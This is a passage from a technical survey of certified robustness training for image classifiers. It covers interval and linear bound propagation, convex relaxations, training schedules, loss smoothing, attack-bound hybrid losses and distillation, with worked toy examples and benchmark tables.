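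Training can change the weights until the bound proves robustness. Suppose the second neuron computes ReLU(bx₁ − x₂), with b = 1 at the start. Near that value the IBP bound at radius 0.3 is 1.1 − 1.3b, so gradient descent on the verified loss lowers b. At b = 0.8 the bound is 0.06, which proves that the network is robust at this input. The true worst margin also rises, from 0.4 to 0.54, so about half of the bound's improvement is extra robustness and the rest is a smaller gap between the bound and the true margin.

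Gowal and colleagues also tighten the bounds at the last layer. If two class scores are 3h and 2h, and h lies between 1 and 2, bounding the scores separately gives a worst-case difference of 3 − 4 = −1, even though the actual difference is h, which is at least 1. Their method merges the subtraction into the last layer's weights and bounds the difference directly.

### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation, or CROWN, keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Active and inactive neurons are already linear. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a straight line above its ReLU and another below it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, use the upper line

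$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),$$

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. (This is not the Zhang who led the work on TRADES.) The lower line is αz, where any α between 0 and 1 is valid. CROWN chooses α = 1 if u is larger than |l| and α = 0 otherwise.

The calculation works backwards from the margin. It replaces each neuron with its linear lower bound if its weight is positive, or its linear upper bound if its weight is negative, and then substitutes the previous layer's formula. It repeats these steps until only the input coordinates remain. The resulting linear function is easy to minimise over an ℓ∞ ball by setting each coordinate to the end of its range that gives the lower value.

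In the two-input network the first neuron is active and equals x₁ + x₂. The second is unstable on [−0.1, 1.1] and enters with a negative weight, so its upper line applies:

$$m \;\ge\; (x_1+x_2)-\tfrac{1.1}{1.2}(x_1-x_2+0.1)\;\approx\;0.083x_1+1.917x_2-0.092 .$$

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.7, 0.2), where it equals 0.35. CROWN proves robustness where IBP could not because the two contributions of x₁ almost cancel before the minimisation. The remaining 0.05 is the height of the upper line above the ReLU at that point. For larger balls the bound falls as 1.25 − 3ε, so CROWN can prove robustness only up to a radius of about 0.417.

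CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw its lines. The original method computes them with the same backward procedure, treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output. For a network with L layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues estimate that this takes about L × n times as much computation as a forward pass, which is too slow for training large networks.

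### Semidefinite and linear programmes

The first certificates used for training were more elaborate than intervals. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) treats networks with one hidden layer and starts from the fact that an ℓ∞ change of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the margin's gradient anywhere in the ball. An input-gradient penalty, by contrast, measures a gradient only at the centre of the ball.

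In a network with one hidden layer, the input affects the gradient only by determining which neurons are active. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore considered every combination of active and inactive neurons, including combinations that no input produces. Finding the worst combination is still hard, so they relaxed the problem to a semidefinite programme, which standard software can solve by optimising over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. For the two-input network, the worst combination has a gradient norm of 2 and the relaxation gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The certificate at radius 0.3 is 1 − 0.3 × 2.41 ≈ 0.28, which is better than IBP's bound but worse than CROWN's.

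This bound on the slope depends only on the weights, so one calculation for each pair of classes covers every input. Solving the programme for a finished network took about ten minutes per pair. To make training practical, Raghunathan and colleagues used the programme's dual, an equivalent problem in which any setting of the dual variables gives a valid bound. Gradient descent adjusts these variables together with the weights. The slowest operation in each step is finding the top eigenvector of one matrix per class pair. On MNIST, a network with 500 hidden neurons reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 65% certified accuracy at radius 0.1.

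In parallel work, Wong and Kolter's *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017) covered deeper networks. It enclosed each unstable ReLU in the triangle bounded by the upper line, zero and z. Finding the lowest margin within these triangles means solving a linear programme with a variable for every neuron. Doing this for every image and every wrong class would take far too long, so Wong and Kolter also used the dual.

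The two-input network shows why the dual helps. For any slope a, ReLU(z) is at most az plus the largest gap between ReLU(z) and az on the neuron's interval. Every choice of a gives a valid bound on the margin:

- a = 0 gives −0.2, the IBP result.
- a = 0.5 gives 0.1.
- a = 11/12 gives 0.35, the CROWN result and the best possible with this method.
- a = 1 gives 0.3.

A poor choice of these variables weakens the bound but never makes it false. Wong and Kolter set them all by a fixed formula, so computing the bound takes a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. But the interval of every hidden neuron must be computed the same way, so the method needs a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues timed a later, faster version on a small MNIST network, and one epoch took two minutes, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training. Wong and Kolter's best MNIST network had a certified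 accuracy of 94.2% at radius 0.1.

A network trained with one certificate may be hard to certify with another. Raghunathan and colleagues compared semidefinite and linear-programme bounds on networks of the same shape at radius 0.1. On the network trained with the semidefinite bound, that bound certified 65% of images and the linear-programme bound certified 1%. On the network trained with the linear-programme bound, the semidefinite bound certified 7% and the linear-programme bound certified 74%. Both networks kept more than three quarters of their answers under PGD attack, so the low figures came from loose bounds, not fragile networks. Raghunathan and colleagues later proposed a tighter relaxation in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), which gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

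### From learned verifiers to intervals

Any dual variables give a valid bound, so a second neural network can supply them. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) trained a predictor, which classifies the image, together with a verifier network, which takes the predictor's neuron values and the label and outputs dual variables. They trained both networks on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a penalty that grows with the resulting bound. If the verifier network is badly trained, the bounds are loose but still valid. Once it has learned to choose good variables, a forward pass replaces the separate optimisation for each image. Dvijotham and colleagues also claimed to have trained the first verifiably robust networks for CIFAR-10.

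In 2018, Mirman and colleagues introduced DiffAI, which applied abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to training. The technique runs a program on a whole set of values at once by enclosing the set in a simple shape, which each operation maps to a new enclosing shape. When the shapes are boxes, the method is IBP. Mirman and colleagues also used zonotopes, which represent each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, so that common inputs can cancel when one neuron is subtracted from another. Zonotopes are tighter than boxes but take more computation. Zhang and colleagues list DiffAI's certified accuracy as 96.6% on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 52.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and credit its boxes with scaling to much larger networks than the semidefinite method could.

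Gowal and colleagues then showed that boxes alone, despite their looser bounds, could beat the tighter methods with the right training. They used cross-entropy on the worst-case scores, merged the last layer as described above, and raised the radius gradually. An epoch on the small MNIST network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven PGD steps. Their certified accuracy on MNIST was 97.8% at radius 0.1 and 92.0% at radius 0.3. They also trained the first network with a non-trivial certificate on ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At radius 1/255, its certified accuracy was 6.1% and its clean accuracy was 16.0%; random guessing would give 0.1%.

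IBP's bounds are loosest early in training, when the network has not yet adapted to them. CROWN-IBP, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, addresses this by using IBP for the hidden neurons and one CROWN-style backward pass for the margins. The cost relative to a forward pass falls from a factor of about Ln to roughly the number of classes. In the two-input network the bound is still 0.35, because intervals are exact for the first layer. The training loss uses a mixture of two lower bounds,

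$$\underline m=(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}},$$

which is itself a valid lower bound for any β between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues usually moved β from 1 to 0 as the radius grew, so that training started with the tighter bound and ended with pure IBP. On MNIST at radius 0.3 they reached 93.0% certified accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they reached 54.0%, keeping β at 1 throughout.

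The backward pass in CROWN-IBP carries a row of coefficients for every output it has to bound, so the computation grows with the number of classes. This is acceptable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for hundreds. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed this growth with loss fusion, which bounds the loss itself. The loss is a single number, so one row is enough. They reported a hundredfold gain in training efficiency and the first training with linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on a reduced ImageNet. Their software also derives the linear bounds automatically for almost any architecture, much as standard libraries derive gradients.

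CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 is the hardest setting that most of these papers share. The first row comes from a 2018 follow-up by Wong and colleagues that reduced the computation the dual method needs.

| Bound used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dual linear programme | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| Learned dual variables | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| IBP | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 46.0% | 33.1% |
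| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 46.3% | 33.4% |

The IBP row overstates how well interval training works on its own. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal's team that this network was also trained on a PGD loss, and that certified accuracy without that loss was 27.1%. These are also older results, and later retuning changed several of them.

### A practical training run

Certified training with IBP rarely works if it starts at the full radius. Gowal and colleagues therefore combined the clean and verified losses,

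$$\kappa\,L(\theta,x,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{ver}}(\theta,x,y),$$

and changed both κ and ε during training. A typical run now goes as follows:

1. Warm-up: train on the clean loss alone, often for a single epoch.
2. Ramp-up: raise ε in small steps from 0 to the target radius, and lower κ from 1 to its final value at the same time.
3. Final phase: keep ε and κ fixed and train until the end of the schedule.

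At ε = 0 the verified loss equals the clean loss, so ramp-up begins as ordinary training and gradually becomes harder. If the weights of the two-input network stayed fixed, the verified loss would rise from 0.31 at ε = 0 to 0.44 at 0.1, 0.60 at 0.2 and 0.80 at 0.3. In a real run the weights adapt at each step, which keeps the bounds tighter. Gowal and colleagues tested training without the gradual increase in ε and concluded that the increase was necessary.

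A mixed loss below the threshold of 0.69 no longer proves that an example is robust, so one has to check the bounds themselves. At radius 0.3 with κ = 0.5, the two-input network has a mixed loss of 0.56, but the lower bound on its margin is −0.2, so the example is not certified.

The final value of κ sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, lowering κ to 0.5 gave 51.0% clean and 27.3% certified accuracy, while lowering it to 0 gave 41.6% and 29.2%. A small κ can also make training unstable. With κ at 0 from the start and a short ramp-up, IBP failed to converge on some of the networks they tried.

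The training radius is often slightly larger than the test radius because this helps the guarantee hold on new images. Gowal and colleagues trained at 8.8/255 for a test radius of 8/255.

### Why the bounds explode, and how to shorten the schedule

The early IBP and CROWN-IBP runs on CIFAR-10 took 3,200 epochs, many of them spent on a slow ramp-up. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) traced the need for such long training to two problems.

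The first is the initial weights. In an ordinary forward pass, positive and negative contributions to a neuron largely cancel, so standard initialisations make the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n for a neuron with n inputs. Interval widths use absolute weights and never cancel. If the mean absolute weight is w̄, a linear layer multiplies the average width by nw̄, and ReLU then halves it. From one layer to the next, the average width therefore grows by a factor of

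$$\text{gain}=\frac{n}{2}\,\bar w .$$

With the default weights of PyTorch, a common software library, the gain is √n/4. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 filters over 64 channels has n = 576 and a gain of 6, so five such layers widen the intervals by a factor of almost 8,000. The largest layer in the experiments of Shi and colleagues had 32,768 inputs, which gives a gain of 45 with the default weights. To avoid this widening, they draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the gain exactly 1.

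The second problem appears during training. If a neuron's upper bound is negative, ReLU turns its interval into [0, 0], which has no width. Gradient descent can therefore tighten the bounds by making neurons inactive throughout the ball. When too many neurons are inactive, the network has less capacity to classify, and no gradient passes through those neurons to reactivate them.

Shi and colleagues added two regularisers for the ramp-up phase. The first penalises wide intervals. With Δ₀ for the average width at the input, Δᵢ for the average width at hidden layer i, k for the number of hidden layers and τ for a tolerance between 0 and 1, it is

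$$R_{\text{tight}}=\frac{1}{\tau k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\tau-\frac{\Delta_0}{\Delta_i}\Big).$$

With τ = 0.5, for example, a layer adds to the penalty only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as the input's.

The second regulariser keeps active and inactive neurons in balance. For each layer, take the centres of the neurons' intervals. Let αᵢ be the sum of the centres of the active neurons divided by the size of the same sum for the inactive ones, and let βᵢ be the corresponding ratio of their contributions to the variance of the centres. Both ratios are 1 when the two groups matter equally, and the penalty is

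$$R_{\text{relu}}=\frac{1}{\tau k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tau-\min(\alpha_i,\tfrac1{\alpha_i})\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\tau-\min(\beta_i,\tfrac1{\beta_i})\big)\Big].$$

The full loss is L_ver + λ(R_tight + R_relu), with λ = λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target). The regularisers' weight λ falls as the radius ε grows and reaches zero at ε_target. The regularisers make it easier to minimise L_ver, which is the only term that provides a proof of robustness.

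Shi and colleagues also added batch normalisation after every layer to rescale its outputs to a stable mean and variance. This centres the intervals near zero, which helps balance active and inactive neurons, and prevents the network from satisfying the width penalty by shrinking every output. They tested the components on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a seven-layer convolutional network trained for 160 epochs, and averaged the results over five runs.

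| Components added to IBP | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 30.6% |
| Batch normalisation | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| Batch normalisation, new initialisation | 45.4% | 32.4% |
| Batch normalisation, both regularisers | 47.6% | 33.7% |
| All of them | 48.3% | 34.4% |

Batch normalisation brings the largest single gain, more than two points of certified accuracy. The new initialisation makes results slightly worse on its own and helps only together with the regularisers. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation reduces the variance of the outputs, which may slow learning early on, when the radius is tiny and training is close to ordinary training.

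The complete recipe reached a higher certified accuracy than CROWN-IBP with loss fusion did in 2,000 epochs. It took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, roughly a twentieth of the earlier method's computing time. On Tiny ImageNet at radius 1/255, it reached 17.6% certified accuracy in 80 epochs, compared with 15.9% in 800 epochs for Xu and colleagues. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every leading method of certified training still uses the regularisation that Shi and colleagues proposed.

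## Why do loose bounds often train better than tight ones?

IBP gives looser bounds than other common relaxations, yet networks trained with it have often reached the highest certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations, then certified each network at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 with the relaxation used to train it. To measure each relaxation's tightness, they plotted the share of images it certified against the radius for an ordinarily trained network and computed the area under the curve.

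| Relaxation | Tightness score | Continuous loss | Sensitivity to weights | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | high | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | high | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | high | 70.2% |

hBox treats linear layers exactly but uses intervals for unstable neurons, and DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound. CROWN-IBP here keeps its tighter bound throughout training instead of moving to pure IBP. Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP came first in five. The exception was a fully connected network for FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP led by 0.7 points.

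Limited proving power does not explain why the tighter relaxations do worse. If every bound of one relaxation is tighter than the matching bound of another, then for any given weights it certifies every input that the looser one certifies. Its best certified accuracy over all possible weights is therefore at least as high. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP in this sense but did worse in all six comparisons, so gradient descent must have missed better weights.

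### Jumps and bends in the training loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the tighter relaxations. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in the weights makes the bound jump. CROWN's bound can jump when it switches between the two possible lower lines for an unstable neuron. Consider a network with one adjustable weight w that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for every w from −1 to 1. When w is zero or less, CROWN uses the flat lower line and also gets 1. When w is just above zero, it uses the sloped line and gets w. Moving w from −0.05 to 0.05 lowers the bound from 1 to 0.05. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. In a large network, any unstable neuron can cause such a jump.

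The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of a shift δ in the first layer's weights. With IBP this function is piecewise linear. CROWN and DeepZ use upper lines with slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on δ, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. Each further layer can multiply the degree of these polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives a worst-case degree of 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

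The five relaxations differ in several ways at once, so the table alone can't separate the effect of jumps from that of tightness. Jovanović and colleagues therefore loosened IBP by widening the intervals before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by a smaller amount that jumped as the bounds changed, so the versions with jumps were always tighter. When the widening was at most 2, the constant version reached 73.4% certified accuracy on MNIST, the version with the fewest jumps 78.3%, and the version with the most jumps 11.3%, which is about what guessing gives. A few jumps did less harm than the extra looseness, but many jumps made training fail. The researchers also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but removing one unfavourable property often worsened another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP.

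### Training tight bounds on a smoothed loss

If jumps and bends are the cause, smoothing them out should let the tighter relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over weights perturbed by Gaussian noise:

$$L_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[L(\theta+\sigma z)\big].$$

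In the one-weight example, the average at w = 0 gives equal weight to both sides of the jump, so for a small σ it is about halfway between 1 and 0, and it changes gradually as w moves. Balauca and colleagues prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if |L(θ)| grows no faster than exp(|θ|^(2−δ)) for some δ between 0 and 2. The noise level σ needs tuning. On a three-layer network, σ = 0.000001 left the CROWN loss jagged, 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat.

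Nobody can compute this average exactly, so they estimated its gradient by sampling. Their first method, PGPE, adds a random change to the weights, subtracts the same change from the original weights, and compares the two losses. It repeats this for 128 random changes, then moves the weights along each one towards the lower loss, in proportion to the difference between the two losses. PGPE does not differentiate the loss, so it can also use bounds that have no gradient. The table gives certified accuracy for a three-layer network. All figures come from the same complete verifier, so networks trained with loose bounds were not penalised for it.

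| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With smoothing, CROWN beats IBP in all four settings, as the explanation predicts. But this reversal is partly due to IBP getting worse, and smoothed CROWN beats ordinary IBP only at the two smaller radii. Balauca and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to PGPE, which explores only 128 directions at a time, and to short training schedules. They also acknowledge that the paradox may have causes other than discontinuity and sensitivity.

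The second method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two noisy copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but for a discontinuous loss this average may not match the gradient of the smoothed loss. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy was 45.4% with IBP, 53.2% with CROWN and 54.9% with CROWN and RGS. CROWN did far better than IBP even without smoothing, so the paradox doesn't hold for every network when certified accuracy is measured with a complete verifier. A wider five-layer network reached 59.3% with smoothed CROWN and 56.4% with MTL-IBP, a loss that mixes attacks with interval bounds. But CROWN still takes too much computation to train CNN7, the seven-layer network that most leading methods use and on which MTL-IBP reached 63.2%.

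### How interval training tightens its own bounds

The difficulty of training with tight bounds doesn't explain why such loose bounds are good enough to certify anything. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied how IBP changes the weights. They started with linear networks, where the smallest box containing all possible outputs is easy to compute. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the radius of that box is |W₂W₁|ε, whereas IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. Propagation tightness is the ratio of the two:

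$$\tau=\frac{|W_2W_1|\,\varepsilon}{|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon}.$$

A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. Near (1, 0.5), the margin of the two-input network is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂). The x₁ terms cancel and the x₂ terms add up to 2x₂, so the margin's true radius is 2ε. IBP adds up the contributions of all four terms without cancelling any and gets 4ε. The tightness is therefore 0.5, which is why IBP could certify only half of the true robust radius. Gradient descent on the verified loss tends to lower the second neuron's weight on x₁, and lowering it from 1 to 0.8 raises the tightness to 2.2/3.8 ≈ 0.58.

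For a larger ReLU network, Mao and colleagues compute the ratio around one input, holding each neuron's state fixed. The result is exact for very small balls around that input. On a small MNIST network, the error was at most about 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1.

An untrained network has very low tightness. In a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights and n hidden neurons, the ratio of the expected radii is about 1.25/√n, or 0.056 for 500 neurons. The ratio falls exponentially with depth. Scaling all the weights doesn't change it, so Shi and colleagues' initialisation stops the intervals from growing but doesn't bring them closer to the true ranges.

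Mao and colleagues also worked out when IBP is exact in a two-layer linear network, where every input connects to every output by one path through each hidden neuron. IBP is exact for all input boxes if and only if, for each input and output, no two of these paths contribute with opposite signs. This is a severe restriction. If all the weights involved are non-zero, then for any two inputs and two outputs, the signs of three of the four overall connections determine the sign of the fourth. Such a network cannot output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. With ten inputs and ten outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs can be chosen freely.

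They then proved, again for linear networks, that IBP training pushes the network towards this restricted form. The proof assumes that the input values lie between −1 and 1, that tightness is the same for every input and output, and that when the weights change, the true widths change by a sufficiently smaller proportion than the IBP widths. Then a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation never lowers the tightness.

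Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same effect in ReLU networks, and also its drawback. The table compares methods on a four-layer convolutional network. COLT attacks the network inside relaxations of its hidden layers and uses no IBP bounds, while IBP-R adds a weak IBP-based regulariser to adversarial training. SABR computes IBP bounds on a smaller box inside the perturbation ball. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

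| Method | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
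| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, IBP constrains the network more than a strong verifier requires, and IBP-R's certified accuracy is almost 11 points higher with a tightness of only 0.033. At 8/255, the tighter networks have higher certified accuracy, probably because verification is harder and depends more on weights that simplify it.

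The same analysis helps explain which architectures suit IBP. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Widening the network kept improving it, with diminishing returns. On test images at 2/255, doubling the width of CNN7 raised IBP-R's certified accuracy from 60.9% to 62.0%, but plain IBP's at 8/255 went from 34.2% to 34.0%.

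### What networks with accurate intervals can represent

Restrictions on the weights need not rule out complicated functions, because many different networks can represent the same function. Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev, which shows that for any continuous function and any error tolerance above zero, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function within that tolerance and that IBP can certify to the same precision. Later work extended this result to other activation functions and examined how hard such networks are to construct. The theorem guarantees that such a network exists, but not that it is small or that training will find it.

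A 2022 result by Mirman and colleagues shows that IBP cannot be precise for functions with points of non-invertibility, such as |x| at zero, where the function switches from decreasing to increasing. The usual network for |x| is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the interval [−1, 1], each neuron ranges over [0, 1], so IBP gives [0, 2], whereas the true range is [0, 1]. On any interval [−r, r], however small, the upper bound is twice the true maximum. This doesn't contradict the 2020 theorem, which allows a small error and a different network for each tolerance.

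Mao and colleagues also mention a proof that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. These results suggest that the low clean accuracy of IBP networks comes at least partly from the size of the networks in use and the solutions gradient descent finds, and not from a strict limit on what intervals can handle.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

If large boxes restrict the weights too much, one remedy is to use smaller ones. Mao and colleagues found that tightness after training depends mainly on the size of the box that IBP propagates, and much less on the radius of the ball that the network is meant to resist. SABR, which *Certified Training* (2022) introduced, works as follows for a ball of radius ε and a chosen fraction λ:

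1. Run an attack such as PGD to find a damaging input in the ball.
2. Draw a box of radius λε centred on that input, and shift it just far enough to fit inside the ball.
3. Compute IBP bounds on this small box and train on the resulting loss.

In the two-input network at (1, 0.5) with radius 0.3, the attack finds the point (1, 0.2). With λ = 0.5, the small box has radius 0.15, and its centre moves to (1, 0.35) so that the box stays inside the ball. The first neuron then ranges over [1.05, 1.65] and the second over [0.35, 0.95], so the lower bound on the margin is 1.05 − 0.95 = 0.10. IBP on the whole ball gives a lower bound of −0.2, and the margin at the attack point is 0.4.

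TAPS divides the network instead of the ball. It computes IBP bounds for the first layers, which gives a box of possible hidden values, and then runs PGD inside that box to find the values that most increase the loss of the remaining layers. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD may underestimate it, so the errors partly cancel. A gradient connector carries gradients from the attacked layers back into the IBP bounds, so both parts train together. *TAPS* (2023) reports much more precise estimates of the worst-case loss than earlier methods. TAPS gains nothing on the two-input network, because the part after the hidden neurons is linear and PGD finds the same −0.2 as IBP. STAPS applies the TAPS procedure to SABR's small box.

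In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) asked whether such elaborate methods were necessary. They call a family of losses expressive if it increases continuously and monotonically with a single parameter α, from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the verified loss at α = 1. SABR qualifies, with λ as the parameter. They then built three simpler examples. Let m_adv be the margin that the attack finds, m̲ the IBP lower bound, and L_adv and L_ver the corresponding losses.

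- CC-IBP mixes the margins and evaluates the loss at (1 − α)m_adv + αm̲.
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses, giving (1 − α)L_adv + αL_ver.
- Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which gives L_adv^(1−α) · L_ver^α.

With α = 0.5, CC-IBP on the two-input network averages 0.4 and −0.2 to get 0.10, the same as SABR. Its loss is 0.644, compared with 0.656 for MTL-IBP and 0.640 for Exp-IBP. CC-IBP's loss never exceeds MTL-IBP's when the loss function is convex, as cross-entropy is. De Palma and colleagues keep α constant during training and usually use a single-step attack, so the extra computation is modest.

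All three values are below 0.69, but they don't prove robustness because they are not verified losses. The mixed margin of 0.10 is positive only because it includes the attack's margin, and an attack can miss the worst point. In the earlier example at (0.9, 1.0), PGD stopped at a margin of 0.2, although the ℓ2 ball also contained a point with a margin of −0.4. IBP's lower bound there is −1.4. With α = 0.1, the mixed margin is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.04, so the loss is low at an input where the network is not robust. SABR has a similar gap because its bound covers only the small box, which in the example at (1, 0.5) is a quarter of the ball's area. Anyone who trains with these losses still has to run a sound verifier over the whole ball for every test input. The verifier usually uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases it can solve separately.

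Giving up the guarantee during training helps most at small radii. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) collects results for CNN7 from a common software library. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, clean accuracy rises from 67.5% with IBP to 77.9% with SABR, and certified accuracy rises from 56.0% to 63.6%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, certified accuracy rises from 19.8% with IBP to 27.7% with MTL-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP, SABR, MTL-IBP and the better of TAPS and STAPS all certify between 35.2% and 35.5% of images, but clean accuracy rises from 48.5% to as much as 54.3%.

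These losses don't succeed by estimating the worst case accurately. De Palma and colleagues found that a closer approximation of the worst-case loss did not always improve the balance between clean and certified accuracy. When Mao and colleagues reduced λ in SABR at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both improved until λ reached about 0.4, below which certified accuracy fell. The best value of α or λ makes the network just easy enough for the chosen verifier to check, so a stronger verifier allows a smaller value.

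### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks keep higher clean accuracy than certified ones. Two papers from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks using distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7 with fixed weights, and the student has the same architecture.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, made the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the neuron values just before the last layer. His method, CC-Dist, adds a regulariser to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature i, let tᵢ be the teacher's value on the clean image. Let h̲ᵢ and h̄ᵢ be the student's IBP bounds, each mixed with the student's value on the attacked image in the proportion α. The regulariser is

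$$R=\sum_i \max\big\{(\underline h_i-t_i)^2,\;(\overline h_i-t_i)^2\big\}.$$

It penalises whichever end of the student's range is further from the teacher. With α = 1, it is an upper bound on the true worst-case distance. The table compares the results of CC-Dist with those of CC-IBP alone, averaged over six runs.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
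|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

Judging by the 95% confidence intervals, every gain is larger than chance would explain, except the change in certified accuracy at 8/255. The teachers are very hard to certify. With a limit of ten minutes per image, the verifier proved robustness at 2/255 for 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images with the teacher and 64.4% with the student.

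Melis and colleagues made the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The student receives the attacked image and is trained to match the teacher's output on the clean one. This replaces the adversarial part of MTL-IBP's loss. Cross-entropy with the correct label keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas matching the teacher sets a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class 90% in a two-class problem, the student's target margin is log 9 ≈ 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. The IBP share of the loss, α, can be very small, and they tested values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on Tiny ImageNet.

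AD-CERT reached 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.8% at 8/255 and 28.2% on Tiny ImageNet. The AD-CERT paper lists earlier MTL-IBP results of 64.4%, 35.4% and 27.7%, but Balauca and colleagues give the first as 63.2% and list 64.4% as accuracy under attack.

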